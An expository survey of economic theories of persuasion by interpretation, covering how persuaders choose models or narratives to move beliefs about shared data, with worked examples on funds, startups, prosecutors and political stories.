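# Persuasion with Models and Competing Narratives: How Learners Are Exploited Through the Explanations They Accept

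## Persuading by interpretation rather than by information

Model persuasion is the attempt to change what people believe by giving them a way to interpret facts they already have. Suppose a mutual fund beat the market last year. A broker who earns a commission tells a client that the result shows the manager is skilled. A sceptical friend tells the same client that plenty of mediocre funds get one good year by luck. Neither disputes the return or offers new facts, but whether the client buys the fund will probably depend on whose explanation he believes.

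Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019), in *Using Models to Persuade*, developed a formal theory of persuasion by interpretation, and their examples extend well beyond finance. Presidential candidates who do badly in the Iowa caucuses tell donors that New Hampshire is the contest that counts. Prosecution and defence build opposite cases on the same evidence. This kind of persuasion is possible because observations support a conclusion only when combined with an assumption about what produced them. Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026), in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, a survey of research in both fields, describe a firm that advertises heavily every December and credits the campaign with holiday sales that might have happened anyway. The firm's sales records may be accurate even if it is wrong about what caused the sales.

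### Models and Bayes' rule

The *state* is the unknown fact that matters for a decision. In this example, it is whether the fund is good (it will beat a cheap index fund in future) or bad. The *prior* is the probability the client gives to each state before he considers last year's return, and the *posterior* is the probability he gives it afterwards. A *likelihood* is the probability of an observation if a particular state holds, such as the chance that a good fund has a high-return year. A *model*, as these economists use the word, is a set of likelihoods, one for every combination of state and possible observation; statisticians call it a likelihood function. The *persuader* proposes a model. The *receiver* adopts or rejects it and then acts. The *default model* is the one the receiver would use if nobody proposed another.

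Bayes' rule turns a prior and a model into a posterior. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's version of the fund example, the client, Pat, initially believes that 20% of actively managed funds are good. Under his default model, a good fund has a 75% chance of high returns in a given year and a bad fund has a 25% chance. The overall probability of high returns is 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.35. Good funds account for 0.15 of that 0.35, so after a high-return year Pat puts the chance that the fund is good at 0.15 / 0.35, or 43%. He buys only if that chance is at least 50%, so he does not buy.

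Now the data stay the same and only Pat's model changes. If he comes to think that every fund, good or bad, has a 30% chance of a high-return year, the return is no evidence of quality and he stays at 20%. If he instead comes to think that good funds always have high returns and bad ones have them one year in five, his posterior becomes 0.20 / 0.36, about 56%, and he buys. (These two models illustrate the arithmetic and do not come from the paper.) Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that whether Pat accepts a model depends on how probable it makes the data he has seen.

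A model is *misspecified* when it leaves out the process that produces the data. A set of models can be misspecified too: someone can be unsure about the numbers and consider a whole range of possibilities, yet still leave out the truth. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, mention a consumer who thinks a price schedule is a straight line when it curves. Even if he is open-minded about the slope, he will be wrong, because no straight line matches the schedule.

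### Facts, tests and interpretations

The most familiar way to influence someone's beliefs is to control which facts they get. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom analysed persuaders who may leave things out but may not lie. For example, a broker might show a client last year's return and not mention the return from the year before. The broker's power depends on knowing something the client doesn't. But a client who knows that the broker has the earlier figure can defend himself by reasoning that the broker would have mentioned it if it were good.

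A persuader can also act before the facts are known, by choosing which test to run. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor and a judge who both think a defendant is 30% likely to be guilty. The judge convicts if, after hearing the result of the investigation, she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He must report what the investigation finds, but he decides whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order. If the investigation always revealed the truth, he would get convictions in 30% of cases.

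The prosecutor can do better with a less accurate investigation. Out of 100 defendants, his best investigation incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows exactly how he designed it and why, but she still has to conclude that an incriminated defendant is as likely guilty as not, and she convicts. She therefore convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, even though she knows that 70 are innocent.

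The prosecutor cannot raise the conviction rate above 60% because of a property that Kamenica and Gentzkow call *Bayes plausibility*, which requires the posteriors, weighted by how likely each signal is, to average to the prior. In the example, the judge reaches 50% with probability 0.6 and 0% with probability 0.4, and 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%. Every conviction needs a posterior of at least 50%, so if the judge convicts with probability *p*, those cases contribute at least 0.5*p* to the average. That average must be 0.3, so *p* cannot exceed 0.6. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that rational updating imposes no other restriction, since for any distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior, some test produces it. Any test that raises the judge's suspicion in some cases must therefore lower it in others, leaving her average suspicion unchanged.

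The argument depends on the prosecutor's commitment to report whatever he finds. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend this assumption by citing, among other cases, the US rule that prosecutors must disclose material evidence favourable to the accused and major medical journals' requirement that researchers register a clinical trial before enrolling anyone. They also show that a persuader without such a commitment can gain no more than one who has it, so their result still gives an upper bound on the persuader's gain when the assumption fails.

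In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory of model persuasion, the persuader chooses the model that the receiver uses to interpret the information, without changing the facts or the tests. Kamenica and Gentzkow instead let him choose the information and hold the receiver's model fixed. The persuader's advantage in model persuasion is a ready explanation, so he needs no private knowledge of the fund. Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that receivers can judge explanations but cannot come up with new ones, much as an audience can tell whether a joke is funny without being able to write it. They also assume that the receiver is *naive*, making no allowance for the persuader's motives or for his freedom to pick a model after seeing the data. These are strong assumptions. A client who asks "and what would you have told me if the fund had lost money?" is no longer naive in this sense. Schwartzstein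 and Sunderam consider more sceptical receivers in extensions of the theory, and report that the main results broadly hold.

Bayes plausibility no longer protects the receiver, as the fund example shows. If Pat sticks to his default model, a high-return year raises his belief to 43% and a low-return year lowers it to about 8%. Weighted by their probabilities of 0.35 and 0.65, those posteriors average to his prior of 20%. Now suppose he has also heard the luck story, in which every fund has a 30% chance of a high-return year, and he uses his default after a high-return year and the luck story after a low-return one. His belief then either rises to 43% or stays at 20%, so his opinion of the fund can never fall. Each step looks reasonable by itself, because the default makes a high-return year more probable than the luck story does (35% against 30%), while the luck story makes a low-return year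 more probable (70% against 65%).

*Tailored Stories* (Aina 2024) builds a theory of this kind of switching. In its leading example, a politician tells voters before an election both that the system is fair and that it may be rigged. Voters who expected him to win adopt the first story if officials report that he won and the second if they report that he lost. Either way, they become surer that he is the rightful winner. A voter who kept to one model throughout could not become surer after both results, whatever the test.

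### Why experience may not correct a wrong model

A bad model can persist even as evidence accumulates. Esponda and Pouzo explain why with *Berk–Nash equilibrium*, a steady state in which each agent acts optimally on the belief that best fits the resulting data among those its misspecified model allows. They measure fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the true probability of an outcome and the probability the agent gives it, with situations weighted according to the agent's own behaviour. In one of their examples, which goes back to the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, an instructor praises or criticises a student after a first performance and then watches a second. The two performances are in fact independent, and feedback has no effect. Students who did unusually badly tend to do better next time, and students who did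 unusually well tend to do worse, because extreme results are rare. The instructor's model leaves out this regression to the mean. The best-fitting belief it allows is that criticism helps and praise hurts, so she criticises more than she should, and the results fit the same belief again. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if behaviour converges in such a setting, it converges to an equilibrium of this kind. The learner then keeps the best-fitting belief its model allows, and more data of the same sort will not correct it.

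The instructor in that story arrived at her model on her own. The theory takes her mistake as given and works out the consequences. Research on model persuasion examines who supplies a model and who gains from it. A consultant selling courses in tough feedback, for example, would profit from the instructor's error and could use her own records to convince her.

Supplied models can also help people, and the risk of exploitation doesn't mean that most of them are tricks. Most patients need a doctor to tell them what a test result means, and might otherwise ignore it. Schwartzstein and Sunderam separate the benefit of being able to use the data from the harm of a slanted interpretation. In one of their examples, persuasion leaves receivers better off than their own default interpretation would, but worse off than the true model would.

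### Two formal meanings of "narrative"

Much of this literature uses the word *narrative* loosely. In their encyclopedia entry *Narrative Persuasion*, Barron and Fries (2024) find no agreed definition in economics and define the term broadly as a causal explanation that makes sense of a collection of events. Formal theory uses two narrower meanings.

In the first, a narrative is a likelihood function, like the models above. "Good funds nearly always have good years" becomes such a narrative once someone puts a number on "nearly always" and specifies how often bad funds have good years too.

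In the second, a narrative is a causal diagram. Eliaz and Spiegler (2018), in *A Model of Competing Narratives*, represent political stories as directed acyclic graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. One of their examples is

trade policy → imports from China → employment.

The arrows show which variables directly cause which, but not the sign or size of any effect. The audience gets those from long-run correlations. People who see that protection goes with fewer imports, and fewer imports with more manufacturing jobs, will read the chain as a case for protection. But if new technology explains the link between imports and employment, these correlations don't support protection, even if they are all accurate.

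So the first kind of narrator supplies probabilities, while the second supplies variables and arrows, with the numbers coming from the historical record. The two are closely related, because adding probabilities to a diagram produces a complete statistical model. But two diagrams can differ in ways that the observed data don't show. For example, a voter might see interest rates and prices rising together. In one diagram, high rates cause high prices, while in another, high prices cause the central bank to raise rates. Both diagrams are consistent with the same correlations, a relation that Ambuehl and colleagues call *Markov equivalence*, so watching the two series for longer would never show which is right. But they imply different outcomes if the bank were to cut rates, which is what the voter needs to know about.

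The theories behind the two meanings also differ on why people adopt one narrative over another. Schwartzstein and Sunderam's receivers prefer the narrative that fits the data better, while Eliaz and Spiegler's public prefers the one that implies a better future.

### What kinds of evidence can establish

Theory can show what follows if people choose between explanations in a certain way, but not whether they do. Ambuehl and colleagues judge that economic applications built on wrong causal models are still largely theoretical.

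Laboratory experiments address the gap most directly. The experimenter designs the process that generates the data, so the true model is known, and can assign explanations at random, so differences in beliefs between groups can be attributed to the explanations. A common worry is that results from short sessions with small stakes don't apply outside the laboratory. Ambuehl and colleagues partly address this worry by noting that raising the stakes by orders of magnitude reduces people's errors slightly at most, and that psychology experiments run over days or weeks often reproduce the qualitative results of single sessions. It is still unclear how often people outside the laboratory meet this kind of persuader.

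Surveys can record the explanations people believe. Andre, Haaland and colleagues (2026) asked more than 10,000 US households and 100 academic experts to explain a surge in inflation in their own words, and coded the answers as causal diagrams. Such answers show what people believe, but they alone don't show where those beliefs came from.

Political text shows which narratives are in circulation. *Automated Identification of Competing Narratives in Political Discourse on Social Media* (2026) describes tracking rival stories through changes in wording, sentiment and the prominence of different actors. A count of posts can show that a story is spreading, but people may repeat a story without believing it, or believe it without acting on it. Market evidence has nearly the opposite weakness. Contracts and prices record what customers did and what firms earned from it, but researchers have to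 infer the beliefs behind those choices.

AI systems appear in this evidence as sources of arguments and explanations, and as receivers of them. When people read what an AI system has written, researchers can measure the effect on those readers much as they would with a human author. Researchers can also check a system's explanation of its own decision by altering the input and seeing whether the decision changes as the explanation implies. When an AI system is the receiver, an experiment can show that a particular system is exploitable under particular conditions, but it is much weaker evidence about other systems and weaker still about people.

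## Theory: how much one persuader can change beliefs about known data

Schwartzstein and Sunderam published their theory of model persuasion in the *American Economic Review* in 2021. Its central result is a limit on how far a persuader can move a receiver's beliefs when both already know the data. The limit is tight enough to protect the receiver in some cases but hardly restrains the persuader in others.

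### How the receiver chooses between models

The persuader and the receiver start from the same prior and observe the same *history*, a record of past outcomes that neither of them can alter. The persuader, who knows the true model, looks at the history and then proposes whatever model suits her. The receiver compares it with his default model by their *fit*, which is the probability a model gives to the history that actually occurred, averaged over his prior:

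fit = the sum, over all states, of (prior probability of the state × likelihood of the history in that state)

Pat's default, for instance, has a fit of 35% after a high-return year. The receiver adopts the proposed model if it fits at least as well as the default. He then updates by Bayes' rule and takes the action that looks best to him. The persuader foresees this and proposes the model that leads to the action she likes most.

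A statistician would follow the same rule if she gave the two models equal weight beforehand and then kept only the more probable one. The rule favours models that make the past look unsurprising, and these need not be the more complicated ones. Suppose an entrepreneur has failed twice, and every success probability between 0 and 1 was equally likely at the start. Under a model with one unknown success probability behind both attempts, the probability of two failures is 1/3. Under a model with a separate unknown probability for each attempt, it is only 1/4. Schwartzstein and Sunderam defend the rule with psychological research on what makes stories convincing, and laboratory tests of the rule itself came later.

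### An entrepreneur's record

An investor is deciding whether to back an entrepreneur's sixth startup. The first two failed and the next three succeeded. The investor initially regards every success probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. His default model, which is also the true one in this example, assumes that all the startups have the same probability of success.

With that prior, the expected success probability after *S* successes in *K* attempts is (*S* + 1)/(*K* + 2). Three successes in five attempts give 4/7, or 57%. The fit is the average of (1 − θ)²θ³ over all possible values of the success probability θ, which is 1/60, or 1.7%.

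A persuader who wants the investor's money tells him that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so only the last three startups count. Three successes in three attempts give an estimate of 4/5, or 80%. Her model gives the two failures a probability of 1/3 and the three successes a probability of 1/4, so its fit is 1/12, or 8.3%. That is five times the fit of the true model, so the investor adopts her model.

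The false model fits better because no single success probability makes both a run of failures and a run of successes likely. It puts a break between the runs, so the probability can be low during the failures and high during the successes. The persuader also chose where to put the break after seeing the outcomes. If they had come in another order, she would have put it somewhere else or not mentioned one.

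She can go further if the investor will consider any model, which Schwartzstein and Sunderam call being *maximally open to persuasion*. She could claim that the best entrepreneurs, those with a success probability above 59/60, always fail twice and then succeed three times, and that nobody else has that record. Under the investor's prior, one entrepreneur in sixty belongs to this group, so the model's fit is 1/60. The true model has the same fit, and the investor breaks ties in her favor. The investor concludes that the success probability is between 59/60 and 1, with an average of just over 99%.

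Nobody would make that pitch in those words, but milder versions are common. Schwartzstein and Sunderam note in their *Online Appendix* that entrepreneurs and venture capitalists often argue that the lessons of early failure are the key to success. If the strongest founders are the ones who fail early, an early failure is a good sign.

### The trade-off between fit and movement

The 99% figure comes from a general result. *Movement* is the largest ratio of posterior to prior probability across the states. If Pat goes from 20% to 50% on the fund being good, for instance, movement is 2.5. Bayes' rule can be written as

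likelihood of the history in a state = fit × (posterior / prior)

A likelihood is a probability, so it cannot exceed 1. The right-hand side therefore cannot exceed 1 in any state, including the one where the ratio of posterior to prior is largest. It follows that fit is at most 1 divided by movement. The persuader can reach this maximum by setting the likelihood to 1 in the state where belief grows most and scaling the other likelihoods in proportion. So, for any posterior she has in mind,

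maximum fit = 1 / movement

People learn nothing from an event that was certain to happen. So the more likely a model makes the observed history, the less it can change people's beliefs.

The persuader's model must fit at least as well as the default. Combining this with the result above gives the limit on what she can achieve, which has to hold in every state:

posterior ≤ prior / fit of the default

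The persuader can also reach any posterior within the limit if the receiver is open to every model. For each state, she multiplies the ratio of the desired posterior to the prior by the default's fit, and uses the result as her model's likelihood of the data. None of these likelihoods exceeds 1, and the resulting model fits exactly as well as the default.

The broker can raise Pat's belief that the fund is good to at most 0.20 / 0.35, or 57%. To reach that limit, she tells him that good funds always have high returns and bad ones have them 18.75% of the time. This model's fit is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.1875 = 35%, the same as his default's, so he accepts it. His belief rises from 43% under his default to 57%, above the 50% he needs to buy. If she told him that bad funds never have high returns, the fit would be only 20%, because Pat thinks only 20% of funds are good. He would reject that model because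 it fits worse than his default.

If Pat had initially believed that only 10% of funds are good, the broker could not have sold him this one. His default model's fit to a high-return year would be 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90 × 0.25 = 30%, so the broker could raise his belief that the fund is good to at most 0.10 / 0.30, or 33%. Raising it to 50% would mean multiplying it by five, and any model that does that has a fit of at most 20%, below the default's 30%.

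The limit differs between states because it depends on how likely the receiver already thinks each one is. A persuader might want to talk the Pat who starts at 20% out of the fund. A model in which only bad funds have high returns, perhaps because their managers take reckless risks, has a fit of up to 80%. That is much better than the fit of his default model, so he would adopt the new one and conclude that the fund is certainly bad. A persuader can therefore use the same high-return year to lower Pat's belief that the fund is good to zero, but can raise it only to 57%.

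Unusual data lets the broker change Pat's beliefs more. Schwartzstein and Sunderam consider a version in which returns can be low, high or very high. Under Pat's default, a good fund has very high returns 15% of the time and a bad fund 5% of the time, so very high returns are rarer than high ones but no more informative. The default's fit to a very-high-return year is 7%. The broker can now claim that such returns occur in all good funds and in no bad ones. Pat rejected this sort of claim before, but its 20% fit is now higher than the default's, so he accepts it and becomes certain that the fund is good.

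### When the true model loses

If a watchdog or an honest adviser has already explained the true model to the receiver and it has become his default, the same limit applies, with the true model's fit in the denominator. The true model therefore protects him less when it gives the history a lower probability. That probability is low in a noisy environment because the true model spreads probability over many possible histories, and the persuader needs only a model that fits the observed one. A history that contradicts the receiver's prior is also improbable under the true model, which leaves room for false models that reconcile the history with the prior.

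Schwartzstein and Sunderam apply this to technical analysis, the search for trading signals in past prices. One advisory firm recommended buying Amazon shares in January 2019 because the price was close to its "support", a level at which buyers supposedly step in. In the formal version, the price moves at random until it touches the support or an upper "resistance" level, and then has a 75% chance of reversing direction. Amazon's price movements that month were more than four times as probable under this model as under a model of purely random movements. Most of this advantage came from the freedom to choose the two levels after seeing the prices. Another analyst used the same prices to recommend selling.

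Their other case is Jim Collins's *Good to Great* (2001), a best-selling management book about 11 companies whose shares went from ordinary returns to fifteen years of exceptional ones. Collins looked for what the companies had in common and offered it as advice. The record of returns was over eight times as probable under a model in which expected returns changed at the moment he identified as under one in which they never changed. When Schwartzstein and Sunderam added almost twenty years of later returns, Collins's model became 23% less probable than the alternative, because the companies had gone back to roughly the returns they earned before their supposed leap. Both cases show that a reader who honestly compared the misleading explanation with the truth, using the data available at the time, could have preferred the misleading one, though they don't show why people believed it.

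This is a reason to doubt the value of disclaimers. Investors who are told that "past performance is not indicative of future results" have been given the true model, but they may still find the broker's more convincing.

### More data can help the persuader

A longer record can make people easier to mislead, although ordinarily it should do the opposite. Schwartzstein and Sunderam showed this with simulated coin tosses. The receiver knows that the chance of heads never changes, but will also consider the claim that only the most recent tosses count. The persuader wants the receiver to overestimate the chance of heads. In histories of 100 tosses, knowing the truth helped the receiver a good deal when the coin rarely landed heads, but made little difference when the chance of heads was moderate or high. The receiver's average error grew as the histories got longer, because a longer sequence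 offers more places to begin a favourable streak.

The persuader keeps her influence as data accumulate only if her options grow too. If she could only choose whether to discard the first one, two or three tosses, her influence would fade as the record grew. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that restriction less plausible, because someone who accepts that a trend can begin at any time has little reason to rule out a recent start.

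The effect is stronger, and can become absurd, when the receiver is open to every model. Suppose the broker tosses a coin in front of Pat, who knows it is fair but is willing to believe that the result has something to do with the fund. Under the true model, heads and tails each have a probability of 50%, so whichever comes up, the broker can raise his belief from 20% to 0.20 / 0.50 = 40%. Two tosses have four equally likely results, which raises the limit to 0.20 / 0.25 = 80%, enough for Pat to buy the fund.

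A real client would refuse to consider a model that links coins to fund managers. When data are noisy, the receiver's protection comes mostly from this refusal, and comparing how well models fit adds little. The theory takes as given which models a receiver will consider, so predicting how much protection he has requires separate evidence about which models those are. Schwartzstein and Sunderam acknowledge that a receiver open to every model is unrealistic, but they assume one to isolate the effect of comparing fits.

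They also prove a general version of the coin example. A persuader who could choose what evidence to gather, and who did not want to gamble on extreme beliefs, would do best to collect as much completely uninformative data as possible, provided it was open to interpretation. Such data would not help Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, because a judge who understood how he had produced it would ignore it.

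How much a persuader can change beliefs therefore depends on whether the data is open to interpretation. Schwartzstein and Sunderam call data *unambiguous* if the receiver will accept only its true interpretation, and *ambiguous* if he will consider others. If a candidate for the US presidency is 29 years old, she is too young to take office, and no pundit can convince voters otherwise. A candidate's long voting record is ambiguous, so her supporters and opponents can each interpret it in ways that help their side.

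With both kinds of data, the receiver in effect updates on the unambiguous facts first, and the persuader then works with what is left:

posterior ≤ (prior updated on the unambiguous data) / (default's fit to the ambiguous data)

More unambiguous data shrinks the numerator towards zero for every false state, so the persuader eventually cannot sustain any given false belief. More ambiguous data shrinks the denominator, because any particular long record is less probable than a short one. Eventually the limit disappears for every state that the unambiguous facts have not ruled out. Suppose undisputed facts about the fund's fees lower Pat's belief from 20% to 10% before the broker mentions last year's return. She can then no longer sell him the fund, as the earlier arithmetic shows.

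In *Informing agents amidst biased narratives*, Jain (2023) studies a well-meaning sender who decides what data to provide when a self-interested narrator may misinterpret it. The receiver adopts whichever of their models fits the data better. The sender has to weigh the precision of the information against the opportunities it gives the narrator to mislead. Jain finds that full disclosure can backfire, which complicates the usual case for publishing more data.

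### Changing the assumptions about the receiver

Schwartzstein and Sunderam relax the assumption that the receiver is naive by letting him mark down the fit of any model that serves the persuader's interest. If he cuts it by a fraction σ, the limit on his posterior becomes

posterior ≤ (1 − σ) × prior / fit of the default

A little scepticism is enough to protect Pat. The broker could bring him to 57% and needs 50%, so the sale fails if Pat cuts the fit of the broker's model by more than 12.5%. The startup investor is much less protected. The story that only the last three startups count fits five times as well as the truth, so he will still accept it if he cuts its fit by up to 80%. If he is open to every model and cuts the fit of self-serving ones by 90%, the persuader can still bring him to 92%. This kind of scepticism works when the default model fits well, but in those cases the listener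 was already fairly safe.

Scepticism can also hurt the receiver. A very sceptical receiver accepts a self-serving model only if it leaves his beliefs almost unchanged. He will therefore reject accurate models that should change his mind, such as a broker's correct account of a fund, because the person proposing them stands to gain.

Another assumption is that the receiver picks one model and discards the other. He might instead average the two conclusions, weighting each by its model's fit. One might expect this to make him harder to mislead, but Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that it can go either way, and the fund example has a case of each. After an ordinary high-return year, the broker can tell an averaging Pat the story he would otherwise reject outright, that only good funds have high returns. It has a fit of 20% and implies certainty, while his default has a fit of 35% and implies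 43%. The weighted average is

(0.20 × 100% + 0.35 × 43%) / (0.20 + 0.35) = 64%

which is higher than the 57% she could reach when he chose a single model. After a very-high-return year, on the other hand, averaging protects him. The broker could make the old Pat certain that the fund was good, but an averaging Pat gives his default some weight and stops at 85%. In general, averaging exposes a receiver whose default fits well, because he gives some credence to stories he would otherwise dismiss. It helps one whose default fits badly. Either way, he is easier to persuade when his default explains the data poorly.

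The theory also assumes that receivers invent no models of their own. If they did, they would be harder for a broker to persuade but also harder to correct. Someone who has already found a pattern in share prices has a default model that fits the data very well, perhaps better than the true model. Schwartzstein and Sunderam suggest this is why academics and honest advisers struggle to convince individual investors that returns are unpredictable.

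The result depends most on the assumption that the persuader cannot change the prior directly. If she could propose a new prior along with a likelihood function, she could tell Pat that nearly all funds are good and that last year's return was inevitable. That model would fit perfectly and produce whatever belief she wanted, so she would no longer face a trade-off between fit and movement. The assumption seems reasonable for an investor who knows how rarely funds beat the market. It is less reasonable for someone who has never thought about the question, and Schwartzstein and Sunderam mention certain laboratory experiments as a possible example.

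Other knowledge may give Pat little protection. Even if Pat is certain that 35% of funds had a high-return year, the broker can still use her best model, because it implies that same share. She would have less freedom if Pat knew how returns relate to quality, such as how often bad funds have a high-return year.

### Data that arrives over time

None of these extensions addresses the persuader's freedom to choose a model after seeing the data. New data should help, because a story fitted to the old results may fail on the new ones. But the persuader may also get to explain the new results. When critics pointed out that some of the *Good to Great* companies had since collapsed, Collins argued that the habits were still good, and compared the companies to people who eat well and exercise and then stop. He also wrote a book about corporate decline, *How the Mighty Fall*.

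Schwartzstein and Sunderam examine a persuader who makes one pitch after the first result and another after the second, with the receiver deciding only at the end. They consider three ways the first pitch might constrain her later.

The receiver might insist that the persuader's second model be consistent with her first. This does not restrict her if he is open to every model. After the first result, she can say that it was inevitable and that there is nothing to learn from it yet. That commits her to nothing, so she can still offer her preferred story once all the data is in.

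The persuader's first model may instead become the investor's default, so that she can later replace it only with a model that fits the data better. On average this helps her. Suppose an entrepreneur's first startup fails, and the persuader says that half of all entrepreneurs fail and then succeed, and that nobody fails twice. If the second startup also fails, that record has zero probability under the investor's new default, so any explanation that allows two failures fits better. She can then convince him that the third startup is certain to succeed.

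The table shows the highest estimate of the third startup's chances that she can produce in an investor who knows the true model and is willing to consider any other. The three records are equally likely beforehand, so the last column is a simple average.

| | Two failures | One of each | Two successes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True model, no persuasion | 25% | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| One pitch at the end, or two consistent pitches | 83% | 92% | 83% | 86% |
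| First pitch becomes the default | 100% | 75% | 100% | 92% |

In the third version, the first pitch changes the receiver's prior for the second. Schwartzstein and Sunderam illustrate this with a coin that either always lands heads or always lands tails. The receiver starts with a 40% belief that it always lands heads. It lands tails twice, and the persuader wants him to expect heads. With a single pitch after both tosses, she can raise his belief in always-heads to 0.40 / 0.60, or 67%. If she pitches after each toss, she can raise it to 67% after the first. The second tails then surprises him so much that she can raise it to 100%.

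They also calculate that this version leaves the entrepreneur in the example worse off on average than a single pitch would, but the calculation appears to contain a mistake. After a first failure, her pitch brings the investor's estimate to 75%. If the second startup then succeeds, they calculate that his estimate ends at 63%, but she could have kept it at 75% by saying that the success was inevitable. The claim that a changing prior can hold the persuader back therefore needs better support than this example.

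All three versions let the persuader revise her story after the new data arrives. If she could not, the new data would be a fair test of it, as the later returns were for Collins's original model. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) discusses a theory by Ba in which a person uses one model at a time and switches when a rival fits the accumulating data better by a set margin. In that theory, a misspecified model never persists against a correctly specified one, because the evidence against it keeps growing. In *Persuasion in the Long Run* (2025), which uses a similar switching rule, the persuader wants the receiver to keep the correct model, because the receiver's alternative is a model under which the persuader's signals carry no information.

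Ba's result concerns a rival model that stays fixed while data accumulates. An investor could meet this condition by writing down the broker's explanation today and checking it against next year's returns, without letting her change it in the meantime.

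## Theory: several persuaders, several audiences and several interpretations

Pat could also get a second opinion, which usually helps when the dispute is about facts. If the broker leaves out a bad year, a rival can mention it, and the broker cannot make Pat forget it. Schwartzstein and Sunderam note that in theories of information disclosure, competition often brings audiences closer to the truth. Competing explanations work differently, because accepting one means dropping another. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's own theory, the receiver hears every persuader's model and adopts the one that fits the data best. A persuader therefore has to offer a better fit than her rivals, and accuracy helps her only if it improves the fit.

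### Rivals who explain the same facts

Suppose the broker wants Pat to think as highly of the fund as possible, a sceptical friend wants the opposite, and Pat will consider any model. (The numbers here apply Schwartzstein and Sunderam's results to Pat and do not come from their paper.) Without the friend, the broker's best pitch raises Pat's belief that the fund is good to 57% and has a fit of 35%. The friend can beat it by claiming that only bad funds have high returns, which has a fit of 80% and makes Pat certain that the fund is bad. The broker would prefer that Pat stay at his prior of 20%, so she replies that every fund, good or bad, was bound to do well last year, which has a fit of 100%. The friend cannot beat this explanation, because any model that changes Pat's belief fits less than perfectly.

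But if the friend keeps to his old story, the broker could beat it with a pitch more favorable to the fund, such as one with a fit of 83% that moves Pat's belief to 24%. The contest ends when both say that the high return was inevitable. This is a Nash equilibrium, because neither can gain by switching alone. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that when one persuader wants the receiver's estimate higher and another wants it lower, the only equilibrium belief is the receiver's prior. In the startup example, an investor who hears from both sides stays at 50% and ignores the record of five startups, although the true model would move him to 57%.

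Whether this protects the receiver depends on the data. If Pat's default model is true, last year's return is weak evidence for the fund and his belief should be 43%. The broker alone pushes it above that level, and adding the friend brings it below. Pat then avoids a purchase that the broker's slanted argument would have led him to make, but only by ignoring real evidence. If the data had been pure noise, like the broker's coin tosses, he would have been right to ignore them.

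More persuaders can also make an accurate belief impossible to sustain. Suppose an adviser wants only for Pat to reach the correct belief of 43%. On her own, she can explain the true model. But no model that leaves him at 43% can have a fit above 0.20 / 0.43, or 47%, so once the friend offers his story, which has a fit of 80%, Pat may become certain that the fund is bad. The prior, by contrast, is always an equilibrium belief when there are two or more persuaders, because once two of them claim that the past was inevitable, nobody can gain by offering a different model.

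An honest persuader can do better by arguing for the true conclusion with a false model that fits the data better. In the startup example, the true model has a fit of 1.7%. Another model leads to exactly the same beliefs about the entrepreneur but fits 29 times better, because under it founders with a 60% chance of success always have her record, and many others have it fairly often. An optimistic persuader could raise the investor's estimate of the entrepreneur's chance of success to 99% when competing with the true model, but only to 76% when competing with the false one. Schwartzstein and Sunderam suggest that this puts a climate scientist who feels obliged to mention random variation in temperature at a disadvantage.

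These results assume that the receiver will consider any model. If he considers only some models, competition may move his beliefs only part of the way towards the prior. He can even overreact if only some of the data are open to interpretation. For example, a company may report poor earnings, which everyone interprets the same way, while recent price movements are good news but open to dispute. Rival analysts' interpretations cancel out the good news, and investors respond too strongly to the bad.

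Schwartzstein and Sunderam say the theory may explain why opinions on subjects such as climate change move so little overall, even though field studies find that a single conversation can change someone's mind. The pattern is consistent with the theory, but it would also arise if most people listened to only one side.

### One pitch for two clients

The broker's problem changes if she must make the same pitch to several clients. Schwartzstein and Sunderam add a second investor, Oscar, who initially gives the fund a 40% chance of being good. Under his default model, good and bad funds both have a 64% chance of high returns, so he learns nothing from last year's result. Like Pat, he buys if he thinks the fund has at least a 50% chance of being good.

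In private, the broker can sell to both. Oscar will accept a model in which good funds always have high returns and bad funds have them 40% of the time. Its fit for him is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.40 = 64%, the same as his default's, and it raises his belief that the fund is good to 0.40 / 0.64, or 62.5%. Pat thinks bad funds are more common than Oscar does, so the same model raises his belief only to 0.20 / 0.52, or 38%. To get Pat to 50%, the broker has to claim that bad funds have high returns at most 25% of the time. Oscar would reject that claim, because its fit for him is at most 55%, below his default's 64%.

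She gains nothing by announcing both models in public. Pat would also hear Oscar's model and prefer it, because its fit for him is 52% and no model that persuades him to buy can have a fit above 40%. A public pitch can also lose her a sale. If Pat's prior were 25%, he would reach 50% under his default model and buy the fund without any persuasion. After hearing the pitch that Oscar needs, he would drop to 45% and would not buy.

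Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that if two people share either a prior or a default model, a broker who could persuade each of them separately can persuade both with one message. A rule that made brokers speak publicly would therefore protect some clients, but only if the audience differed in both priors and default models. A persuader who can sort her audience and address each group in private can give each group a different message.

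### Stories prepared for every outcome

Aina studies a persuader who has to speak before the evidence arrives. He can't fit his story to a known result, which would be his main advantage, so he makes up for it by offering several stories at once, like the politician who tells voters both that the system is fair and that it may be rigged.

An example with illustrative figures, which are not Aina's, shows when this works. Suppose a voter thinks the politician is 60% likely to be the rightful winner, and he wants to raise that to 80% whichever result officials report. Because of the trade-off between fit and movement, a model that takes her from 60% to 80% can have a fit of at most 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. So he offers one model that gives a reported win a probability of 0.75 and a reported loss 0.25, and another that does the reverse. The voter adopts the first after a reported win and the second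 after a reported loss, and ends at 80% in both cases.

Now suppose she starts at 20% and he wants her at 50%. The best possible fit for a model that moves her there is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, so each model gives the other report a probability of 0.6. Whichever result officials report, the model he prepared for the other result fits better, and the voter adopts it. Under that model, a rightful winner always gets the report he designed the model for, so the actual report makes her certain that he is not the rightful winner.

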